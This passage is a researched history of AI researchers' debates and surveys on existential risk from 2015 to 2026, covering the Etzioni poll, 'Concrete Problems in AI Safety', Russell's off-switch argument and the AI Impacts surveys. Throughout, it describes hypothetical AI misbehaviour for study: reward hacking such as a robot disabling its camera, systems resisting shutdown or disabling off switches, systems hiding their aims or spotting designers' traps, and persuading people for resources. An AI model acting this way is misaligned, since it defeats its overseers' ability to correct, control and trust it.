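Bengio made a different argument in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview with Knight (2016). Asked whether AI might start to improve itself and escape control, he said that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said programs learned slowly, from millions of examples, and got better only at something very specialised. This accurately described the programs of 2016, but people who were worried about much later machines could accept all of it.

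Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, went further and questioned how much intelligence can achieve. He thought Good, in arguing for an intelligence explosion, had treated intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". As an example, he said he had spent an hour reading and thinking about the news from the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too.

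He added that computer scientists know of a wide class of problems on which cleverness does not help, because nobody will ever have enough computing power. In some of these, each extra item doubles the work. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024.

But these limits also apply to people. To escape human control, a machine would only have to do better than people at a few solvable problems, such as planning, persuading or earning money. Norvig agreed that intelligence helps with many problems, but his examples do not show whether these are among them.

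Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, tried to work out what an intelligence explosion would need, and listed four steps:

1. The system runs experiments on the world.
2. From these it discovers simplifying structures, which spare it calculations that would otherwise take too long.
3. It designs and builds new computing mechanisms and algorithms.
4. It gives these new mechanisms autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the whole process and produce still more powerful "offspring".

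Dietterich thought only the last step was dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. He expected most of the systems an automated designer produced to fail, but he could not rule out an intelligence explosion if the process was repeated enough times. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on, as engineers already do when they test new devices. He accepted that "devious" systems talking people into giving them more resources made great science fiction, but he thought such limits were easy to set in practice. A sceptic about the explosion and a believer in it could therefore agree on the danger but disagree about whether people would keep to the limits. Tallinn, for example, had told Karnofsky in 2011 that competition would push owners to let their systems act without waiting for a human.

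Some researchers thought that understanding how the programs work was enough to remove the fear. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote a June 2016 essay for *Wired* titled "Deep learning isn't a dangerous magic genie. It's just math". In the passage reprinted in UW CSE's *Oren Etzioni in Wired* (2016), he granted that deep learning could translate languages and beat the best human Go players, but called it "far from magic". Bart Kosko wrote for Edge that algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications, and so were unlikely to wake up one day and take over the world. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan countered this argument in the same Edge collection, though they were not replying to Kosko. They wrote that programmers understand each step, but a machine takes billions of steps, and nobody can work out the resulting behaviour by reading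 the program. They thought people should worry about machines with too little intelligence for their jobs before worrying about all-powerful ones.

### Distraction and hype

Ng thought that talk of killer robots distracted from unemployment. He expected AI to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. At a conference in San Francisco in early 2015 he called mass unemployment the worst case, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). Two years later he went further, saying that hype about evil AI served to whitewash the loss of jobs, according to Stanford GSB (2017). Bengio told Knight that he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment than about computers taking over.

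LeCun also worried that hype would harm AI research. In a 2013 post, which Alexander quotes from a *Slate* article, LeCun wrote that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Each disappointment had led to cuts in research budgets, and deep learning researchers had only just come back into favour. But that hype had promised quick success, and Bostrom had not. Bengio blamed the hype on companies that wanted to announce a revolution and journalists who wanted a story about a genius in a garage.

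Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions often overlooked AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe called this argument nonsense and compared it to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

The comparison refutes Etzioni's complaint but not Ng's. Newspapers and governments can attend to only so many things, so talk of extinction might crowd out talk of jobs, though nobody measured whether it did. The organisers in Puerto Rico had put the economy, law and the intelligence explosion on one programme, so a single conference could at least cover all three. Even if the warnings did draw attention away from jobs, they could still be true. Krueger thinks this dispute began the later rift between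 AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms from AI already in use.

### The email debate in Montreal

Bengio's group argued about these questions by email in early 2015. The press was full of simplified versions of Bostrom's ideas, and Bengio had gone on Radio-Canada to play them down. He sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger immediately replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely".

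Krueger later published this first message, in which he complained that the research priorities attached to the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He wanted the field to refocus on the risks, and he thought political change mattered even more, because many countries and companies would find the immediate gains from powerful AI more attractive than safety. On "fear-mongering", he considered some distortion in the press a minor drawback compared with the benefit of public awareness.

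Krueger also pointed his colleagues to a darker passage in the priorities, about systems that resist being switched off or given another task. The passage called systems without this tendency "corrigible" and cited a paper about them. Krueger quoted that paper's conclusion that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to design even a shutdown button for an intelligent agent. He recommended Kruel's interviews for a wider range of opinion, having recognised four names there, including Legg's.

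Krueger counted 66 replies in the discussion. He wrote 21, Bengio, his main opponent, wrote 11, and other people on the list wrote the remaining 34. In 2013 Krueger's labmates had seemed surprised that he had a view on the subject at all, but now Bengio, the head of one of the world's leading deep learning groups, was repeatedly writing to him about it while he was still a student. Krueger believes that researchers took part only because the press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves.

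He recalls open mockery from almost everyone he talked to, and Bengio saying that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". He quotes his own message at length but not the replies, so his account is good evidence that people at a leading laboratory argued seriously about the risk, but much weaker evidence for his opinion that the other side argued badly.

Attitudes softened over the following year. When Knight asked in January 2016 whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, the LessWrong member V_V (2016) still counted him among the sceptics, with Ng and LeCun. Viktoriya Krakovna, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute, replied in the comments that the three men's views differed. Ng thought human-level AI was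 "ridiculously far away" and that forecasts beyond five years were useless. LeCun and Bengio also thought advanced AI was far off, but they approved of people thinking about its long-term safety.

Krueger, by now Bengio's doctoral student, commented in the same thread that all three had shifted their views and that attitudes in machine learning had made "tremendous progress", though he doubted they would change fast enough. He was an advocate and glad to see signs of success, but the interview supports his claim about Bengio. There is less evidence that Ng's views had shifted, as he repeated his remark about Mars that March.

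### Lists of names

Writers on both sides tried to settle what AI researchers thought by naming some of them. *Popular Science* wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence. Ramez Naam asked what actual AI researchers thought of the risk and quoted four, including Michael Littman of Brown University, whose department reported that he had been quoted. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) quotes him calling predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic.

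Alexander published a counter-list in May 2015. He considered only full professors at good universities who had written many highly cited papers, and very well respected scientists at large companies. They also had to have made several strong statements about a coming singularity or an extreme risk from superintelligent AI. He found ten living researchers who qualified, including Russell, Legg, McAllester, Sutton and Marcus Hutter, and added Turing and Good.

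People could qualify for the list by expecting superintelligence soon, even if they did not fear it. Moravec was included, although he welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision in London, wrote that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006 and was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", which is not a prediction of catastrophe. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, said only that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable.

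Even ten people who all feared extinction could not show how common the fear was. If 1,000 living researchers were eminent enough for Alexander's list, ten names would be 1% of them. The true share could be far higher, because the list leaves out anyone who was worried but had never said so in public. Alexander also looked for people with a particular view, with some help from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so the share could hardly be estimated from the names he found. Naam's four sceptics have the same problem. To estimate a share, a researcher has to choose the group first, then ask all of its members, or a random sample of them, the same question.

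Alexander wanted to refute the idea that no real expert was worried, and a list with a few good examples was enough to do that.

One of Alexander's readers added that people who expect great things from AI are more likely to enter the field, so even a perfect count of researchers' opinions would overstate the case for superintelligence. Alexander replied that if critics dismissed AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, they would have nobody left to trust.

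He also doubted that there was much controversy. As he read them, sceptics and believers both thought that a few bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. LeCun had given this reading some support by saying that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for thought and precautions, like the bioethics panels that came before the wide use of genetic engineering. Eric Horvitz had likewise told an interviewer that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Krakovna (2015) summed up the common ground in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, as the view that hype is bad and research into risks is good.

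That is about as much agreement as there was in the open letter in January, and people reached it despite a large difference over the odds. LeCun called a takeover extremely unlikely, while Tallinn had put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. People with such different estimates can support the same small research budget, but they will disagree over a large one.

### Oren Etzioni's poll

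In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it had one question. Etzioni gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of people |
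|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under a headline to the effect that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of respondents saw no danger worth planning for.

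Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked only when respondents expected superintelligence, which did not show whether they saw it as a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the experts in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would therefore imply that two of the best-known people warning about superintelligence were unconcerned. It would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. Dafoe and Russell suggested that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

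This fully rebuts Etzioni's conclusion, because a Fellow who answered "more than 25 years" might have expected superintelligence in 2045 and been frightened of it, or expected it in 2500 and never thought about it. The other answers are more informative. The 20 Fellows who said "never", a quarter of those who replied, could hardly fear a superintelligence, and none of the 80 expected one within ten years.

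Dafoe and Russell then overstated their own evidence. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of the most cited AI authors gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only 29 of those authors had replied, and the 15% includes bad outcomes short of catastrophe. The 29 gave existential catastrophe alone an average chance of 8%. These answers show that some leading researchers took the danger seriously, but not that experts in general were worried.

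Bostrom's institute, FHI, where Dafoe was a research associate, sided with them, reporting that a more detailed comparison by the two had found similar results in the surveys. This is plausible, because the most cited authors in the earlier survey gave 2050 as their median date for an even chance of human-level AI. One would therefore expect few researchers in 2016 to predict superintelligence before 2041.

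Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had graciously accepted an apology by email. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still thought that scientists should judge statements about the risk by data, and that his article had offered data nobody else had. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about as a prospect 50, 100 or more years away, but that it was neither urgent nor imminent. A Fellow who shared that view would have ticked "more than 25 years" despite thinking the risk worth considering.

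## AI safety becomes a research field, 2016 to 2022

At the start of 2016, a machine-learning researcher who wanted to work on loss of control over AI had hardly anywhere to publish. By 2022, major conferences had hosted safety workshops, Berkeley had a research centre, leading companies had safety teams, and a few hundred people did the work full-time. Much of this work was about accidents, which researchers could study without taking a position on extinction.

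### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented AI safety as the prevention of accidents, in which a system built for a particular task does something harmful and unexpected. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Dario Amodei, had told Tallinn five years earlier that there might be no bomb to defuse. The paper described five problems, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

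| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing the task | Disables its vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | Proper checks cost too much to do often | Has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but can rarely ask the owner |
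| Safe exploration | The system does harm while trying things out | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Habits learned in one place fail in another | Cleans a factory floor as if it were an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treated an old worry, that a machine might pursue its goal in unintended ways, as a set of engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. Suppose a robot in an office with ten messes can clean one a minute, and at the end of each minute it loses a point for every mess its camera still sees. If it cleans steadily, it loses nine points in the first minute and 45 in all. If it switches off the camera at once, it loses none, even if it never cleans anything.

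The obvious repairs open new loopholes. A robot that earns points for each mess it cleans has a reason to make more messes, like Russell's vacuum cleaner. If the designers reward it for using bleach, because more cleaning usually takes more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Capping the reward doesn't help either, because the robot with its camera off already has a perfect score.

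Amodei and colleagues suggested ten or so partial defences against systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives. In one, a second system searches for scenes that the robot rates as clean but a person would call dirty, though this checker would have to be more powerful than the robot. In another, designers deliberately leave a loophole open and stop the robot if it uses it, though a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and avoid it. They thought a full solution would be very difficult, but researchers could test each idea on existing programs. The problem had already appeared in an earlier experiment, where an automated design process that was meant to produce a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

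Much of the thinking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came from people whom AI researchers had dismissed. MIRI had already studied "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward, and reward hacking is a broader form of that problem. "Concrete Problems" even mentioned that if a person supplies the reward, the system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. But it listed FHI and MIRI under "Futurist Community" and called MIRI's work more philosophical than its own. It said of scenarios with superintelligent agents that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents".

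*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the subject respectable. It also partly answered Andrew Ng's complaint that nobody could work productively on such a distant danger, because it proposed experiments that a student could start the same week. But it did not argue that an accident could kill everyone, and described the risk of larger accidents only as harder to gauge. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could agree with nearly all of it, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many researchers feared extinction. Those who did fear it could still see the paper as part of their field. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark paper" in a field that focuses on the long-term risks of AGI.

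The paper predicted that the same problems would become more important as systems gained autonomy, so work on weak systems would also help with strong ones. Its own remark about the trap gives a reason to doubt this, because a method that works on a robot too simple to recognise a test may fail on one that can.

### Workshops and the Asilomar principles

Krueger remembers the problem gaining some legitimacy in 2016, with the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference. The workshop was probably "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016, in *CfP*) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked in the past will work on new and possibly hostile inputs.

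A second edition followed at NIPS, another leading conference, later that year. In their abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the organisers called the subject "reliability engineering" and gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. CSER, which co-sponsored the event, described its 29 papers as AI safety, so an author could have taken part out of interest in either reliability or safety. CSER also said that such workshops embedded safety in the wider field and gave researchers somewhere to publish.

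Some people adopted the word "safety" without the concern about existential risk. The White House and Carnegie Mellon University (2016) ran a public workshop on safety and control for AI on 28 June. Its examples included a driverless car passing roadworks on a rainy night. An attendee's *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* seem to describe the same meeting. The speakers wanted far more rigorous safety checks, but the attendee found a general belief that people's ability to control AI in the long term "was not a serious issue".

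By 2019 organisers were more open about the link. In the abstract for *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICLR workshop that May, they wrote that many faults of current systems could get worse in more advanced ones. About 100 people came, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019).

In January 2017 the institute also held a conference at Asilomar, where the sceptical AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The conference produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Unlike the open letter of 2015, they mention existential risks by name, and they call for efforts against such risks "commensurate with their expected impact". A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe near zero could accept that wording and still believe that very little effort was needed.

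### Berkeley's centre and Russell's book

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. His partners included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel. The funder hoped a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build a career in it. It also said Russell seemed more focused on reducing risks from AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, which shows how unusual he still was two years after Bostrom's book. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246.

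Russell explained the centre's main idea to the public in *Human Compatible* (2019). The book developed his earlier proposal for machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

For example, suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing her 10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected result is 2 points. If it waits and she switches it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected result is 6. This robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone, unlike the delivery robot in the dispute with LeCun, which gained by disabling its switch.

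The value of waiting depends on her judgment. If her decisions were no better than a coin toss, waiting would be worth only 1 point, and the robot would do better to ignore her. A robot that became certain of her wishes would also gain nothing by waiting. Russell's proposal therefore makes a machine easier to control while it is unsure and the person knows best, but leaves open what happens when the machine understands a decision much better than its owner does.

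### How large the field was

The best early spending figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which covers organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. These organisations spent about $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and FHI, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, which soon looked low because in March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years.

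These totals overstate the growth in research. The estimate assumes that a company spends $300,000 a year on each researcher, so when someone moved from a charity to DeepMind, estimated spending rose even if the person did the same work. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had roughly one each. The three company figures are based on conversations and hiring rumours.

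By September 2022, AI safety had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 others, according to McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). Riedel and Deibel compiled a database of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) and found about 360 conventional publications from safety-focused organisations between 2016 and 2020, or about 70 a year.

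The company teams built shared tests, which let researchers compare methods as they did elsewhere in machine learning. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, which Shane Legg helped to write, are tiny simulated worlds with a built-in hazard. In one, an agent has to reach its destination without irreversibly changing its surroundings. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, an agent has to move through a three-dimensional space while avoiding dangers. Burden et al. report that standard algorithms did badly on both.

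Amodei and colleagues had already seen a problem with one remedy, deducting points for every change the agent makes. An agent that loses points whenever the room differs from its starting state will also try to stop people from moving the furniture.

### Doubts within the field

Researchers who took the risk seriously also began to question Bostrom's version of the argument. He had given most attention to a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", argued that people usually build a somewhat worse version of a technology first, especially when many of them are trying to build it. He still expected danger, and in one of his scenarios companies and governments hand more and more work to systems that pursue measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, and people gradually lose their influence without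 any sudden takeover.

Eric Drexler of FHI expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources, and doubted that it would be one general agent. His critics replied that many jobs do not divide neatly and that a general system would probably be more profitable.

Ben Garfinkel questioned instrumental convergence by comparing AI design to aeroplane design. A plane's windows could be open or closed in many combinations, but engineers always choose the one in which all are closed. Similarly, even if most possible AI systems would seek power, designers may pick from the few that would not. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them, because that is harder to notice than an open window.

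Burden et al. conclude that the argument survived in a weaker form. Joe Carlsmith, in the most thorough assessment they knew of, estimated in 2021 that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was 5%. People in the field could therefore think that catastrophe was unlikely and still spend their careers trying to prevent it.

### From mockery to polite indifference

Krueger had been openly mocked in Montreal, but from about 2016 he noticed people politely changing the subject instead. He felt as if they saw him as a member of a cult. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work. When he asked whether they were worried, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their research area.

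Interviews by Vael Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, provide a check on Krueger's memories. In February and early March 2022, Gates spoke to 86 researchers who had papers at one of two leading conferences the year before, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates's first email to them did not mention risks from advanced AI. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, and not all of those could have defined it.

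Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Many agreed, partly because they already saw such failures. Gates gave the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and went round in circles collecting bonuses, never finishing the race. Others expected ordinary progress to solve the problem, or pointed out that people are not perfectly aligned with each other either.

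Fewer accepted the second argument, that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Some said designers would not build them that way, and others said people could physically stop a machine or not tell it that it could be switched off. A number thought AGI would never exist. Some said, as Legg and Ng had years before, that it was hard to foresee a system's failures before anyone knew how to build it. Gates had considerable sympathy with this view.

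The interviews support Krueger in that most of the researchers showed little interest in changing fields, even after discussing the arguments. Some said they would need a specific problem or an incentive, and one had tried long-term safety work but found it depressing without a community. But the arguments were often new to the researchers, which suggests that some of their apparent indifference was due to unfamiliarity, a cause missing from Krueger's anecdotes.

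The interviews are weak evidence that mockery had stopped, because people who found the subject silly were less likely to agree to an hour-long interview with a stranger. Gates also argued back, which may have made the interviewees more agreeable, and Russia invaded Ukraine before the interviews were over, which may have made some of them more worried about disasters. Most of the interviewees were men in the later years of a doctorate in the United States or Europe. They were more representative of the people who write conference papers than of the profession's leaders.

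### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

When Gates asked researchers what worried them about AI, they often mentioned bias, privacy, surveillance and manipulation. These are the subjects of AI ethics, a field that developed at the same time as AI safety but became increasingly separate from it.

Krueger blames the split on zero-sum thinking, the belief that attention to extinction must take attention away from present harms. He cites "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", a June 2016 *New York Times* essay by Kate Crawford, who soon afterwards co-founded the AI Now Institute. She argued that the affluent white men who dominated the debate might well see a superintelligent predator as the greatest threat, but that AI was already a threat to people who faced discrimination.

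AI ethics researchers also objected, on more technical grounds, that safety researchers misunderstood how AI fails. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 paper with real accidents. They cite nothing later than 2020, so their criticism probably dates from about then. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could already review how operators behaved but rarely did, and the official investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. A safety researcher might instead say that the system lacked oversight.

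Raji and Dobbe also objected to defining an accident by what the designer intended, because designers expect some of the harm their systems cause. For example, companies need millions of faces to train facial recognition, and they rely on poorly paid workers to label disturbing images. A system that does exactly what such a company wants is aligned with the company, even though the people it harms had no say. Raji and Dobbe wanted those people to have a real way to object.

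Safety researchers did not generally deny that these harms mattered. Amodei and colleagues had written that they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, and listed both as related problems. *Safe Machine Learning* (Chiappa and Leike, 2019) put biased data and shutdown problems on one map, which ran from short-term to long-term problems and from faults to misuse. Gates gave the usual reason for keeping the subjects apart, which was that work on fairness in today's systems probably does less to make much more advanced systems safe. Gates called this an intuition.

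The Uber case shows that the two groups needed each other more than their quarrel suggests. An off switch doesn't help if the people in charge have stopped paying attention, whether the machine is a car or a superintelligence. But the two groups also disagreed about who should decide what AI is for, which better engineering cannot settle.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 changed

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Earlier ones were mostly good at the single task they were trained for. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. A user could describe a task in ordinary words, and the same model would add numbers, summarise a text, write a poem or hold a conversation. In 2016 Bengio had reassured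 an interviewer that programs got better only at something very specialised, but with GPT-3 this was no longer true.

Researchers also found that when they increased a model's size, training data and computing power by some factor, its prediction error shrank by that factor raised to a small constant power. If the constant is 0.05, ten times as much of all three cuts the error by about 11%, and ten million times as much cuts it by more than half. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They made it plausible that companies could get far more capable systems by spending more, without the new idea that LeCun had thought was missing.

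Forecasters used computing power in a similar way. One model, called biological anchors, estimated when someone could afford to train a system as large as a human brain on the hardest human tasks. It gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2055.

GPT-3 was better evidence about how soon general AI might come than about whether it would be dangerous. It completed text and did not seem to pursue a goal, so it did not much resemble the single-minded agents in Bostrom's book. Burden et al. found it impressive but inconsistent in its reasoning and often biased. They called such models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had warned about the models' bias and environmental impact.

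Nearly two years after GPT-3, many of the people Gates interviewed still thought AGI would need a different approach from deep learning. Gates finished the interviews just before several new systems came out in April and May 2022, including DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved earlier during those two months, and by June it was 2030. To qualify, a system had to be able to pass for a person in conversation, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, which is much less than AGI would require.

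## What surveys of AI researchers have found since 2016

The early polls could not show how many AI researchers feared extinction, because Alexander Kruel and the team of Müller and Bostrom had questioned groups that were not typical of the field, and Oren Etzioni had asked only about dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, whatever their views on the subject. They repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, so the answers can be compared over eight years.

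### The 2016 survey

Grace's team invited 1,634 researchers, and 352 of them (22%) replied. Scott Alexander summarised the results on his blog, Slate Star Codex, where he disclosed a close personal tie to Grace. He thought the respondents were a good cross-section of mainstream opinion.

The main questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines only to match a typical person in most professions. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability was 5% for the worst outcome and 20% for the best.

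Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective. About 39% called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field, 31% called it moderately important, and 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable.

Alexander found this combination odd, and compared the respondents to people who agree that the poor need money more than they do but keep their money anyway. Andrew Ng had given a more straightforward reason the year before, saying he saw no productive way to work on a danger so far off. The respondents estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, so many of them may have agreed with him.

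### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two surveys, one from before the release of ChatGPT and one from after. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers from the same two conferences replied, 17% of those the team contacted. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The researchers from the four new venues had much the same opinions as the others.

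The team kept the question about five outcomes and added a more direct one. It asked some respondents how likely they thought advances in AI were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. In 2023 a third group gave the probability for the next 100 years. In both years the median was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about control. The median for the 100-year version was 5%.

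The answers about control are hard to reconcile with the others, because loss of control is only one way AI could lead to extinction and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, but the team had assigned the versions at random. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

Wording also affected the averages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question was 16.2%. The extinction question covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and it does not require respondents to split 100% between good and bad outcomes.

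Newspapers reported the 2023 result as researchers thinking there was a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The median does not show that researchers agreed on 5%. Suppose nine researchers give these answers:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 80%

The median, or middle answer, is 5%, which only one of the nine people chose. The mean is 16.4%, more than three times as high, mostly because one person said 80%. If that person had said 30%, the mean would have been 10.9% and the median still 5%. Four people put the risk at 2% or less, and another four put it at 10% or more. Someone could therefore use correct figures to describe this group as either mostly unworried or deeply worried.

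In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

When asked how far concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify whose concerns, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind. A researcher could therefore give extinction a 5% chance and still think that most people who talked about it were confused.

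Respondents also doubted one step in the classic argument for existential risk, that AI systems would try to gain power. The survey asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, such as the ability to explain their own actions accurately. Taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

### The survey of December 2024

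AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

The median answer to the general extinction question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the team combined all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were still 1% or less, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

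| Survey | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, all versions | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

Researchers were somewhat more worried at the end of 2024 than in 2023, but not twice as worried, even though the median doubled in those fourteen months. In 2023, 47% of the people who answered the general version had already said 10% or more. The median reaches 10% once that share reaches half, which takes only a few people in every hundred moving from 5% to 10%. In the invented group above, the median doubles if the one person who said 5% says 10% instead, while the mean rises by barely half a point. The real mean rose by about two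 points.

Their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive changed more. They gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. They were still divided on whether progress should slow down. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the same. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

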